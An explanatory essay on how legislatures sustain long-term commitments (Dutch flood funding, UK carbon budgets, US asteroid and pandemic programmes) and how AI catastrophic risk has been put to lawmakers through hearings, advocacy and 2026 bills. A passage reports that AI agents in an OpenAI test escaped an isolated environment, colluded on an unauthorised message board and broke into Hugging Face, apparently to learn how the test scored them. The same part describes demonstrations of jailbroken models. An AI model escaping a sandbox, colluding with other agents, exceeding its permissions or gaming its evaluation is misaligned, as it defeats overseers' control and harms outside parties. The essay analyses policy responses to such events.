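Staging also leaves later governments with most of the bill. Restemeyer and colleagues ask who can guarantee enough money for the later works. Even if the sea reaches the agreed level on schedule, a finance minister who had no part in the agreement could refuse to pay.

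## What keeps a commitment going after attention fades?

A finance minister who refuses to pay for a later stage of a policy may never have heard the original warning. Either somebody has to persuade each new legislature again, or an earlier legislature has to create a *commitment device*, which is a statute, fund, office or reporting duty that makes the policy harder for later legislatures to drop.

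Such a device can be useful even if it is easy to repeal. Suppose a programme needs 40 years of funding and a new legislature arrives every four years. If each of the ten legislatures has a 20% chance of dropping the programme, the chance that it survives them all is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a device cuts that chance to 5%, the programme's odds rise to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. (This treats each legislature's decision as independent. In practice a programme that has lasted 20 years is probably safer than a new one.)

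### Winning the later votes

The political scientist Hugh Heclo wrote in the 1970s that governments both "puzzle" (work out what to do about a problem) and "power" (gather enough support to do it). *Puzzling, powering and perpetuating* (2016), a study of the Delta Committee, adds a third task for problems that last for decades. *Perpetuating* a decision means ensuring that later politicians still see why it matters and that somebody still has the power to carry it out. Otherwise opponents can use scientific uncertainty, or a sudden change in public opinion, to dismantle what an earlier government built.

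According to the article, the Dutch made their decision last by creating a Delta Act, a Delta Fund and a Delta Commissioner. The order of events suggests that the policy did not depend on public attention to survive. By Vink's count, newspaper coverage of climate change was falling after 2009. The coalition that had appointed the committee collapsed in February 2010, and the Delta Act took effect in January 2012 under a government led by a different party.

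But we cannot tell from one case whether the policy would have ended without these devices. Veerman's party, the Christian Democrats, was in both coalitions, and a country partly below sea level might have kept funding it anyway.

### The Dutch devices

The Delta Act added the fund, the commissioner and a yearly programme to the country's Water Act, so a government that wants to abolish any of them has to ask both chambers of parliament to change the law.

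The commissioner leads the programme and advises the cabinet, but does not control the budget. Three people have held the post since 2010. The current one, Co Verdaas, advised the government in July 2025 to review how it would pay for the work in the long term. In the Deltaprogramma for 2026, the cabinet replied that pressure on the fund would grow and promised to begin a review.

The minister must send the programme to both chambers every year, and it arrives on the day the government presents its budget. *Deciding for tomorrow, today* (Pot, 2020) helps explain why this timing might matter. It examines what makes decisions about water infrastructure *forward-looking*, meaning that governments anticipate developments that could make a lock or barrier less effective over its life. Short budget and election cycles work against such decisions.

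Pot treats a decision as the meeting of four fairly independent streams: problems, solutions, politics and *choice opportunities*, which are occasions when an organisation's rules require it to decide something. A flood creates such an occasion by accident, but the yearly programme creates one every September, whether or not anybody is thinking about floods. A good forecast needs an occasion like this, when somebody has to respond to it. One of the propositions Pot defended with her thesis is that better decision-support tools are not enough to make governments look ahead.

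Every six years the programme also reviews its whole strategy, which can change plans such as those for the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam. New findings on sea-level rise suggest that the barrier will need replacing 10 to 20 years earlier than its designers intended, and water infrastructure can take up to 30 years to plan and build. In 2020 Pot reported that officials expected to start the decision process around 2030. The advice in the second review, published in September 2026, is to start preparations now. In 2025 Verdaas had called for urgency without alarm, much as the committee had in 2008, writing that the existing works would last for decades and that there was fortunately still some time to prepare.

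### What the Dutch have paid for

The Delta Fund's money has not kept up with the cost of the work. An earlier version of Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* put the money available until 2050 at €27.4 billion and the need at €30.8 billion. Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, which summarises the 2026 programme, puts the available money at about €29 billion and the costs at about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion. The province of Zuid-Holland estimates €28 billion available and €40 billion needed, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*.

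| Estimate | Available to 2050 | Needed | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Delta Programme figures | €27.4 billion | €30.8 billion | 89% |
| 2026 Delta Programme | €29 billion | €38 billion | 76% |
| Province of Zuid-Holland | €28 billion | €40 billion | 70% |

The province was lobbying for more money and may have counted the costs differently. But in the programme's own figures the gap grew from €3.4 billion to €9 billion even though the budget rose, mainly because more dykes need strengthening than engineers had thought. Spread over 2015 to 2050, €29 billion is about €0.8 billion a year. The Delta Committee had asked for €1.2 to €1.6 billion a year until 2050, before more than a decade of inflation. (The regional water boards and other authorities also contribute, so the fund is not the whole of the spending.)

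Governments can also weaken a fund without openly cutting it. By 2026 the Delta Fund was short of cash for its planned work, partly because the government had withheld compensation for rising prices and pushed money into later years. It covered the shortfall by bringing forward about €225 million from 2027.

Progress has been uneven. *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts the Netherlands 82% of the way to basic flood protection for everybody by 2050. Much of that protection must predate the programme, since the Dutch already had dykes. Progress on coping with water shortages and progress on planning towns and farmland for a harsher climate are each at only about 10%, with a large margin of error.

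*Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), by the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examines the freshwater programme. Nearly three-quarters of the measures it studied from the first phase, between 2015 and 2021, ran late. The 15 measures in the main water system were three years late on average. The first phase cost €513 million, 40% over its budget of €365 million. These were supposed to be the easy measures, and many had been planned before the programme began. The second phase is also running late. Measures more often went to plan when the minister paid part of the cost and involved local authorities early. The court wants the minister to set more concrete goals, which would also make it easier for parliament to notice a failure.

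On 7 September 2026, after a summer in which the Rhine fell to its lowest level in 80 years, Verdaas presented the second review. Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) concludes that continuing on the present course is not an option. The Netherlands spends a total of just over €11 billion a year on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation, about 1% of national income. Verdaas wants at least 2%, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

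The government published its budget eight days later. The province of Groningen responded that the cabinet cared about flood safety but was setting aside less money in the longer term for fresh water and climate adaptation (Westerwolde Actueel, *Reactie provincie Groningen op de Miljoenennota 2027*, 2026). The province has its own interests to defend, and parliament can still amend the budget. Even so, the Dutch mechanisms have been much better at keeping ministers' attention on the subject than at securing full funding.

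### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 relies on a legal target and has no fund. The House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. The Act required the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050, and Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019.

The act divides the distant goal into five-year carbon budgets, each a limit on total emissions. Ministers must set a budget about 12 years before it begins, so the government that sets one will probably not be in office to meet it. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must reply. Ministers can loosen a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must ask for the committee's advice first.

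That procedure has stopped the government from weakening a budget at least once. In 2011 the coalition government agreed to a budget for 2023 to 2027 on condition that it could review the figure in 2014, and the Treasury hoped to use the review to weaken the budget. The committee advised that not enough had changed to justify this, and the government left the budget unchanged. The courts have enforced the act too. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court found that the government's plans for meeting its budgets fell short of what the law required.

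Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The act was not the only cause, since the financial crisis and the pandemic also cut emissions. Much of the fall came from replacing coal with gas and wind, which happened partly for other reasons.

To end the commitment, Parliament would have to repeal the act in public, with the committee's reports on the record. It has not done so, though the parties no longer agree on the act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, although most Conservative MPs had supported it in 2008.

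A government can also keep the act and drop the measures needed to comply with it. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 while saying he still supported net zero. The act could not prevent the delay, though it gave critics a way to measure its effect.

### A deadline for finding asteroids

In 2005 the US Congress gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across. An asteroid that size could destroy a large metropolitan area. The law did not fund the search. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not reach the goal on its existing budget, and did not recommend starting a new programme.

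In 2009 NASA spent about $4 million on its asteroid search. By 2014 the budget had grown to $40 million, but the agency had found only about 10% of the objects. The increase began before February 2013, when an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. That event helped sustain the funding. By the deadline at the end of 2020, NASA had found about 40% of an estimated 25,000 objects.

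The best hope of reaching 90% is now NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that is expected to cost about $1.2 billion. In 2022 NASA proposed cutting its funding for the following year to about $40 million, less than a quarter of what the agency had planned, because other missions needed the money. Congress provided $90 million, and NASA committed to a launch by June 2028. Even if the telescope works as planned, it will probably need about ten years to reach the goal, almost two decades after the deadline.

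Congress avoided paying for the 2005 mandate without repealing it, by passing small budgets for years. The law imposed no penalty on anybody for missing the 2020 deadline.

The mandate still had some use. Auditors, scientists and members of Congress could all cite the same number to show how far behind NASA was. This probably helped the telescope's supporters, but the evidence is circumstantial, since improving technology and the shock of Chelyabinsk also helped them.

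### Pandemic money

Pandemic preparedness in the United States closely follows Downs's cycle of attention. As bird flu spread in 2005 and 2006, Congress provided about $6 billion to prepare for a human pandemic. It added more than $7 billion during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and about $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. In 2016 Congress took seven months to approve $1.1 billion of the $1.9 billion President Obama had requested for Zika.

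Routine preparedness funding shrank between outbreaks. The main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to about $675 million in 2020, a cut of roughly half after inflation. The national stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 masks during the swine flu pandemic, and nobody fully replaced them. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held perhaps 13 million usable N95s, while the federal health department estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

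Even COVID-19 did not end the cycle. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $88 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, and Congress did not provide it. The country's main preparedness law, passed in 2006 and renewed in 2013 and 2019, partly expired in September 2023. Congress had not passed a full renewal by the end of 2025.

Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022. The Trump administration reportedly left it without staff in 2025, although the law establishing it remained in force. That August, the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The administration also proposed ending the federal programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies. In January 2026, the United States left the World Health Organization.

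Supporters of these decisions argue that the money was going to unsuitable vaccines or to work the states should do themselves. Whatever their merits, the decisions show that an office set up by law offers little protection if the president does not want to use it.

The surges did leave behind an agency, BARDA, which the 2006 law created to pay companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies. It was ready to fund COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

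### How hard is it to stop?

| Commitment | What a later legislature must do to stop paying | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Delta Fund | Change the Water Act to abolish it, or approve a smaller yearly budget | The fund survives, but covers about three-quarters of the expected cost |
| UK Climate Change Act | Repeal the act, or fund too little to meet its targets | No repeal, though one large party has promised it; governments have delayed some measures |
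| US asteroid search | Keep the yearly budget small | Congress did this for years, then paid more |
| US pandemic preparedness | Let laws expire and leave grants or stockpiles to shrink | This has happened repeatedly between outbreaks |

The commitments that lasted best are those that a legislature has to end openly. But Dutch and British politicians agreed unusually widely when they passed their laws, and that agreement may explain both why the laws were strong and why they survived. Badenoch's promise will test how well the British act protects the commitment without that agreement.

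None of the four fully protects the money. A legislature that approves a budget every year can approve too little, and voters are much less likely to notice a shortfall than a repeal. An advocate might therefore ask for a rule that makes the shortfall visible, such as one requiring a yearly statement of what the work costs, what the budget provides and which dykes will have to wait.

### Should one legislature tie the hands of the next?

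There is a serious democratic case against commitment devices. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", and argued that every law should expire after 19 years. Voters in 2050 will know better than today's voters how far the sea has risen and what else needs money. If a protected fund pays for dykes that turn out to be unnecessary, those voters lose the hospitals they could have had instead. The objection is stronger when experts dispute the risk, because one side of the dispute writes its view into law.

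Advocates can reply that delay also limits a later parliament's choices, since it cannot have a barrier in time if nobody has started building one. That justifies early spending in some cases, but it leaves open how much say later voters should have over the rest of the programme.

Reporting duties leave later legislatures mostly free to change course. The Climate Change Committee and the Delta Commissioner give advice that elected politicians can reject, and a later legislature can abolish either one by an ordinary vote. Members who have to read an annual report are also freer in one sense than members who have never heard of the risk, because they know what they are choosing.

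However, whoever appoints the experts behind a report and decides what they measure has some influence over later debates, and a minister who rejects official advice usually suffers politically. A legislature can limit that influence by appointing experts with different views, publishing their assumptions and requiring them to say when a risk has become smaller. It could also make the reporting duty expire after, say, 20 years unless members renew it.

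A protected fund is harder to defend in this way, because it takes money out of the ordinary competition between programmes. The Dutch fund is less protected than it sounds, since parliament still approves its budget every year. This annual approval lets later members change their minds, and it is also how the fund ended up €9 billion short.

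## How has AI risk been put to legislatures, and what have they done?

People who want precautions against advanced AI have seldom persuaded a legislature to create a fund like the Dutch flood fund, which may be short of money. Many of them worry most about *loss of control*, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They especially fear losing control of a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

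Until 2026, legislators mostly heard about AI risk as a prediction. Then AI *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into another company's computers, and Congress had an event to investigate. By early December 2026, its members had held hearings and written many bills, but Congress had not passed a law on the safety of the most advanced systems, as the European Union and a few American states had.

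### The hearings of 2023

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He asked Congress to set up an agency to license the most capable systems.

The subcommittee heard three more witnesses in July. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, focused on a fairly near danger. He warned that within two or three years AI might give people the knowledge that most of them now lack to make biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, said human-level AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away. He guessed that the right regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely.

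The third witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he told the senators that nobody yet knew how to control AI that matched or exceeded human abilities, and that building it could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. He also described the enormous benefits it could bring if it were safe. He proposed setting basic safety requirements and making any company that broke them take its system off the market.

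Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, said the public kept calling AI "scary". He thought the witnesses' testimony reinforced people's nightmares but their proposals could address those fears. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether Congress would "actually do anything". Another senator feared that the two parties' agreement could give way to inaction if they did not move soon.

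The witnesses did much of what research on fear appeals recommends. They described a severe threat and proposed specific responses, and Bengio's estimate was a form of conditional assurance. But the main response required Congress to create a new regulator for an industry it barely understood, and Hawley's question suggests that even interested members doubted Congress would act.

In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it. Some of that money would have gone towards making AI more capable. According to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, Congress did little to follow up. In November 2026, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quoted John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, as saying, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

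### ControlAI's blunt warning

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has the best-documented record of warning legislators bluntly. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, in roughly equal numbers from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three agreed to back a public statement acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

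García Martínez does not begin by claiming that AI could kill everybody. A parliamentarian would ask how, and she thinks a policy adviser lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She starts instead with a sentence that scientists and company heads signed in 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Then she lets the parliamentarian read the names, which include Altman, Amodei and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. (The sentence gives no date or probability, so people with very different forecasts could sign it.)

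She explains the technology only after that, and she keeps it simple because 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. She tells them that AI is "grown, not built". Developers train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules, so they cannot inspect the rules to see how it will behave. She also compares AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. She prefers arguments that people can repeat, because a parliamentarian who signs must be able to defend the decision to colleagues and constituents.

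She brings newspaper articles and polls to show that voters care. In one poll ControlAI ran with YouGov, 87% of the British public supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Showing politicians such polls is sensible if they underestimate public support for prevention, as American state legislators did when asked about disaster preparedness. Finally, she makes a clear request.

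Some listeners reacted as the extended parallel process model predicts for people who feel threatened but helpless. They pointed out that governments had not even managed to remove suicide videos from the internet, so could hardly control something as powerful as AI. García Martínez replies that this is why governments should act before companies release the technology. That is a good argument for urgency, but it gives a discouraged legislator no reason to think regulation would work.

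The campaign then grew quickly. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). More than 110 British lawmakers had backed its campaign, and about half of those it briefed now did so. It says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament, where its staff testified. Its one employee in Canada and one in Germany had briefed about 50 lawmakers between them, and two months later the total was more than 100. ControlAI also reports briefing over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, though it doesn't say how many were members, and helping US constituents send more than 195,000 messages.

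ControlAI reported all these figures itself. The lawmakers chose to meet its staff, and García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. If she had approached a hypothetical 700 people to get 70 meetings, a third of the 70 would be only about 3% of those approached. No comparison group heard a milder version of the pitch, so the results cannot show whether naming extinction increased or reduced the number of signatures. The rise from a third to a half might be due to a better pitch, more news about AI, or a growing list of colleagues who had already signed.

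The campaign disproved the prediction that politicians would refuse to sign a warning about extinction. But the British supporters called for targeted regulation, which is much less than the global ban ControlAI wants, so their support doesn't show that 110 politicians favour a ban. On the scale of outcomes, signatures count as public statements, and debates and hearings count as attention. The most concrete result by March 2026 was an amendment that one supporter had proposed to a British cybersecurity bill. Parliament had not yet discussed the amendment.

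ControlAI defends its bluntness by arguing that countries will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, and keep making them when politics changes, only if their leaders understand what is at stake. This is plausible, since a member who signed up for a milder reason might withdraw once sacrifices are required. A fair test would be how the 110 members vote on a measure that requires them.

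### Advocates who leave out extinction

Many other groups ask for less and say less about catastrophe. In September 2026, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than two dozen advocates on the left and right (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). They asked the Trump administration to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing the security of *frontier models*, the most advanced AI systems. People who disagree about superintelligence can agree that the public should know how the government checks these models.

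Others emphasise harms that people could suffer now. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained, in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), that state laws focus on risks from the biggest companies. The same questions about testing and regulation are not asked about threats closer to everyday life, such as attacks on banks, schools and hospitals.

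A third group appeals to national competitiveness. At a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its edge in AI if Congress ignored key national security concerns. Robert Atkinson, a technology think tank founder and critic of the extinction warnings, also spoke. The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) quotes him as telling members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. Advocates can therefore seek that funding without first convincing legislators that AI could cause extinction.

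Parliamentarians have told García Martínez that company heads exaggerate the power of AI in order to attract investors. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This addresses the suspicion of a financial motive, though people without one can still be wrong about the risks.

A subtler version of the suspicion is that companies may support a weak federal law to escape stricter state ones. Several proposals in the autumn of 2026 gave critics some reason to believe it.

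### When agents broke into a real company

By April 2026, members of Congress were already uneasy about what AI companies had built. Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos Preview because it could quickly find and exploit security flaws, and both Anthropic and OpenAI gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Members had just seen a separate demonstration of *jailbroken* models, whose safeguards had been bypassed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that the demonstration showed how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and asked for guardrails.

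Pfluger used the same word that Blumenthal had heard from the public in 2023, but he was describing something he had just watched on a screen. A demonstration like this makes a present danger easy to grasp. It shows much less about loss of control, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user wants.

The July incident was closer to the danger that Russell had described. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens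 OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

This was a focusing event, but the damage was small compared with a hurricane's. It showed that agents could cooperate without permission and get past a leading company's safeguards, but not that they could cause a catastrophe or that people would be unable to stop them.

On 9 September, Hawley opened an inquiry. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and accused it of knowing that the agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. METR's assessment had not established when OpenAI found out. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated and published a detailed report. House members had earlier asked the company for incident logs by 24 August and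 received some of them a week late.

Mother Jones dismissed the Senate inquiry as a "mild concession" to public opposition. Letters and questions do show only that legislators are paying attention, although Hawley's could have brought out facts needed for a later bill.

Hawley wrote seven weeks after the break-in became public. The same week, on 8 September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation and accused AI companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. The next day OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety requirements. By 10 September senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan bill. According to LaCasse, people who knew about the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main reason for them.

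If they were right, one insider's warning did more to start those talks than the break-in did. But Coxon's warning might have had little effect a year earlier, before senators had read about agents escaping from a test. That incident probably made the warning believable, and OpenAI's request made a bill look less like an attack on the industry.

Even so, the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety soon stalled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws, and give companies a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment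 on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that month that Hawley and Blumenthal, who had appeared together in 2023, were still asking congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own.

### The bills

The table compares five of the main proposals for a federal law.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main requirement | Strongest penalty or power |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut down their systems | Fines of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
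| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development until a new agency has rules | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, openness about the results and independent evaluation | A judge could suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
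| SAFE AI Act (outline only) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency | Civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so they had probably been preparing it already. The bill might not have applied to the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model and began their attack inside a test.

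Defying the Kill Switch Act could cost a company $20 million a day. For companies that offer a system to others, the act applies only if the system earned at least $500 million in the previous year. At that threshold, 25 days of penalties would equal that year's revenue from the system.

The FRONTIER Act began before the break-in, as a draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws, which would make the federal rules a minimum, but Obernolte had not yet agreed. Warnings and incidents may persuade both parties that a law is needed without helping them agree on how far it should override state laws.

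Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made the most drastic proposal, a ban on artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That is broader than the usual meaning, and opponents could argue that it covers systems people already use. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. But it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

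Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Sanders, asked about alarmism, said he would "rather be called an alarmist" than a father or grandfather asleep at the wheel. In early December he called for treating AI development as a national emergency. The language of emergency suits a temporary pause better than a permanent ban and a new department, which would have to last long after the sense of emergency had faded. Sanders does try to show that the problem can be solved, by comparing a ban with the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union.

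A failed bill can still influence the next one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, based his own plan on the Sanders and Casar bill.

Anthropic's draft came from the industry, and a company that says its product could be catastrophic has good reasons to want regulation and to want to write it. The draft includes a narrow power to block a model, which only a federal judge could use. It would also override some state laws, including California's, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER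 Act.

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the SAFE AI outline all require danger to be imminent or immediate, so they could come too late for a risk that grows slowly or a system that hides what it is doing. The audits, evaluations and incident reports are slower precautions, and they matter more when nobody expects the harm soon.

### After the election

In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. One exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. A slightly clearer September poll, cited in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was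 developing too fast.

On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes all three giving different reasons for it. Jacobs, a California Democrat, talked about models that break out of tests and hack other companies. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, mentioned the incidents and experts' warnings. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, mentioned neither. She said companies should show that they had "done their homework" and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards. The senators who backed Nunn-Lugar in 1991 also voted the same way for different reasons.

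House members from both parties also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the caucus plans to help write bills and assess the causes of any AI malfunction. This could be useful if legislators trust a caucus more than outside lobbyists, as they did in Zelizer's experiments with veterans' bills. Someone in Congress would also be ready for the next focusing event.

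Proposals for a special committee on AI went less well. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen wanted one, but Sanders and Ron Wyden, who both expected to lead committees, did not immediately endorse it. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from existing committees made no sense, though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

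Democrats still need Republican votes after the election. They won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if they all agree, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto from President Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

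The AI measure with the best chance of passing quickly was a set of restrictions on chip sales, meant mainly to keep chips from China rather than to make AI safer. Calls for restrictions grew in November, while Congress was finishing the defence bill it passes every year, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to that bill. The restrictions would impose a real cost on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A general law on AI safety has no similar annual bill to which it could be added.

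### The laws that passed

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, is the broadest law and potentially the most expensive. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks, including problems controlling the models, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021 as product safety regulation. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made such models prominent, so neither extinction warnings nor the incidents of 2026 can explain most of the law.

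California's two AI safety bills show how much industry opposition matters. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test the largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

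Warnings about catastrophe put both bills on the agenda, but the one that passed was the one part of the industry could accept. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the law's main duties. Publishing a plan can still constrain a company if outsiders can hold it to its promises. But Bogen has a point that such laws mostly let companies write their own safety plans.

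New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million and brought the requirements closer to California's. The law requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

In 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to choose independent organisations by 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Both bills were introduced in early 2025, long before the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot have inspired them. It may have helped with the timing, because in September Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on independent oversight. He is also a possible presidential candidate, and several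 other possible candidates were publishing AI plans that month.

| Law | Best explanation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Product regulation that legislators extended after ChatGPT | Compliance work, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Warnings, with terms that part of the industry accepted | Reports, and fines of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Warnings, with much lower fines after negotiation | Reports, and fines of up to $3 million |
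| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Existing proposals, perhaps with help from the incidents | Work for a state agency and auditors |

None of these explanations is certain, because warnings, lobbying and news often came at the same time. But the first state laws came before AI agents attacked a real company, and Congress still had no law more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. This order of events counts against the simplest explanation, that legislators did nothing until the attack.

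### The money

Legislatures have been slower to spend public money on AI safety than to pass laws that make companies write reports, which cost taxpayers little. The British institute that tests advanced models is one of the clearest exceptions. In April 2023 the government promised an initial £100 million for an AI taskforce to make the technology safe and help Britain compete. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour kept it after defeating the Conservatives in 2024 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

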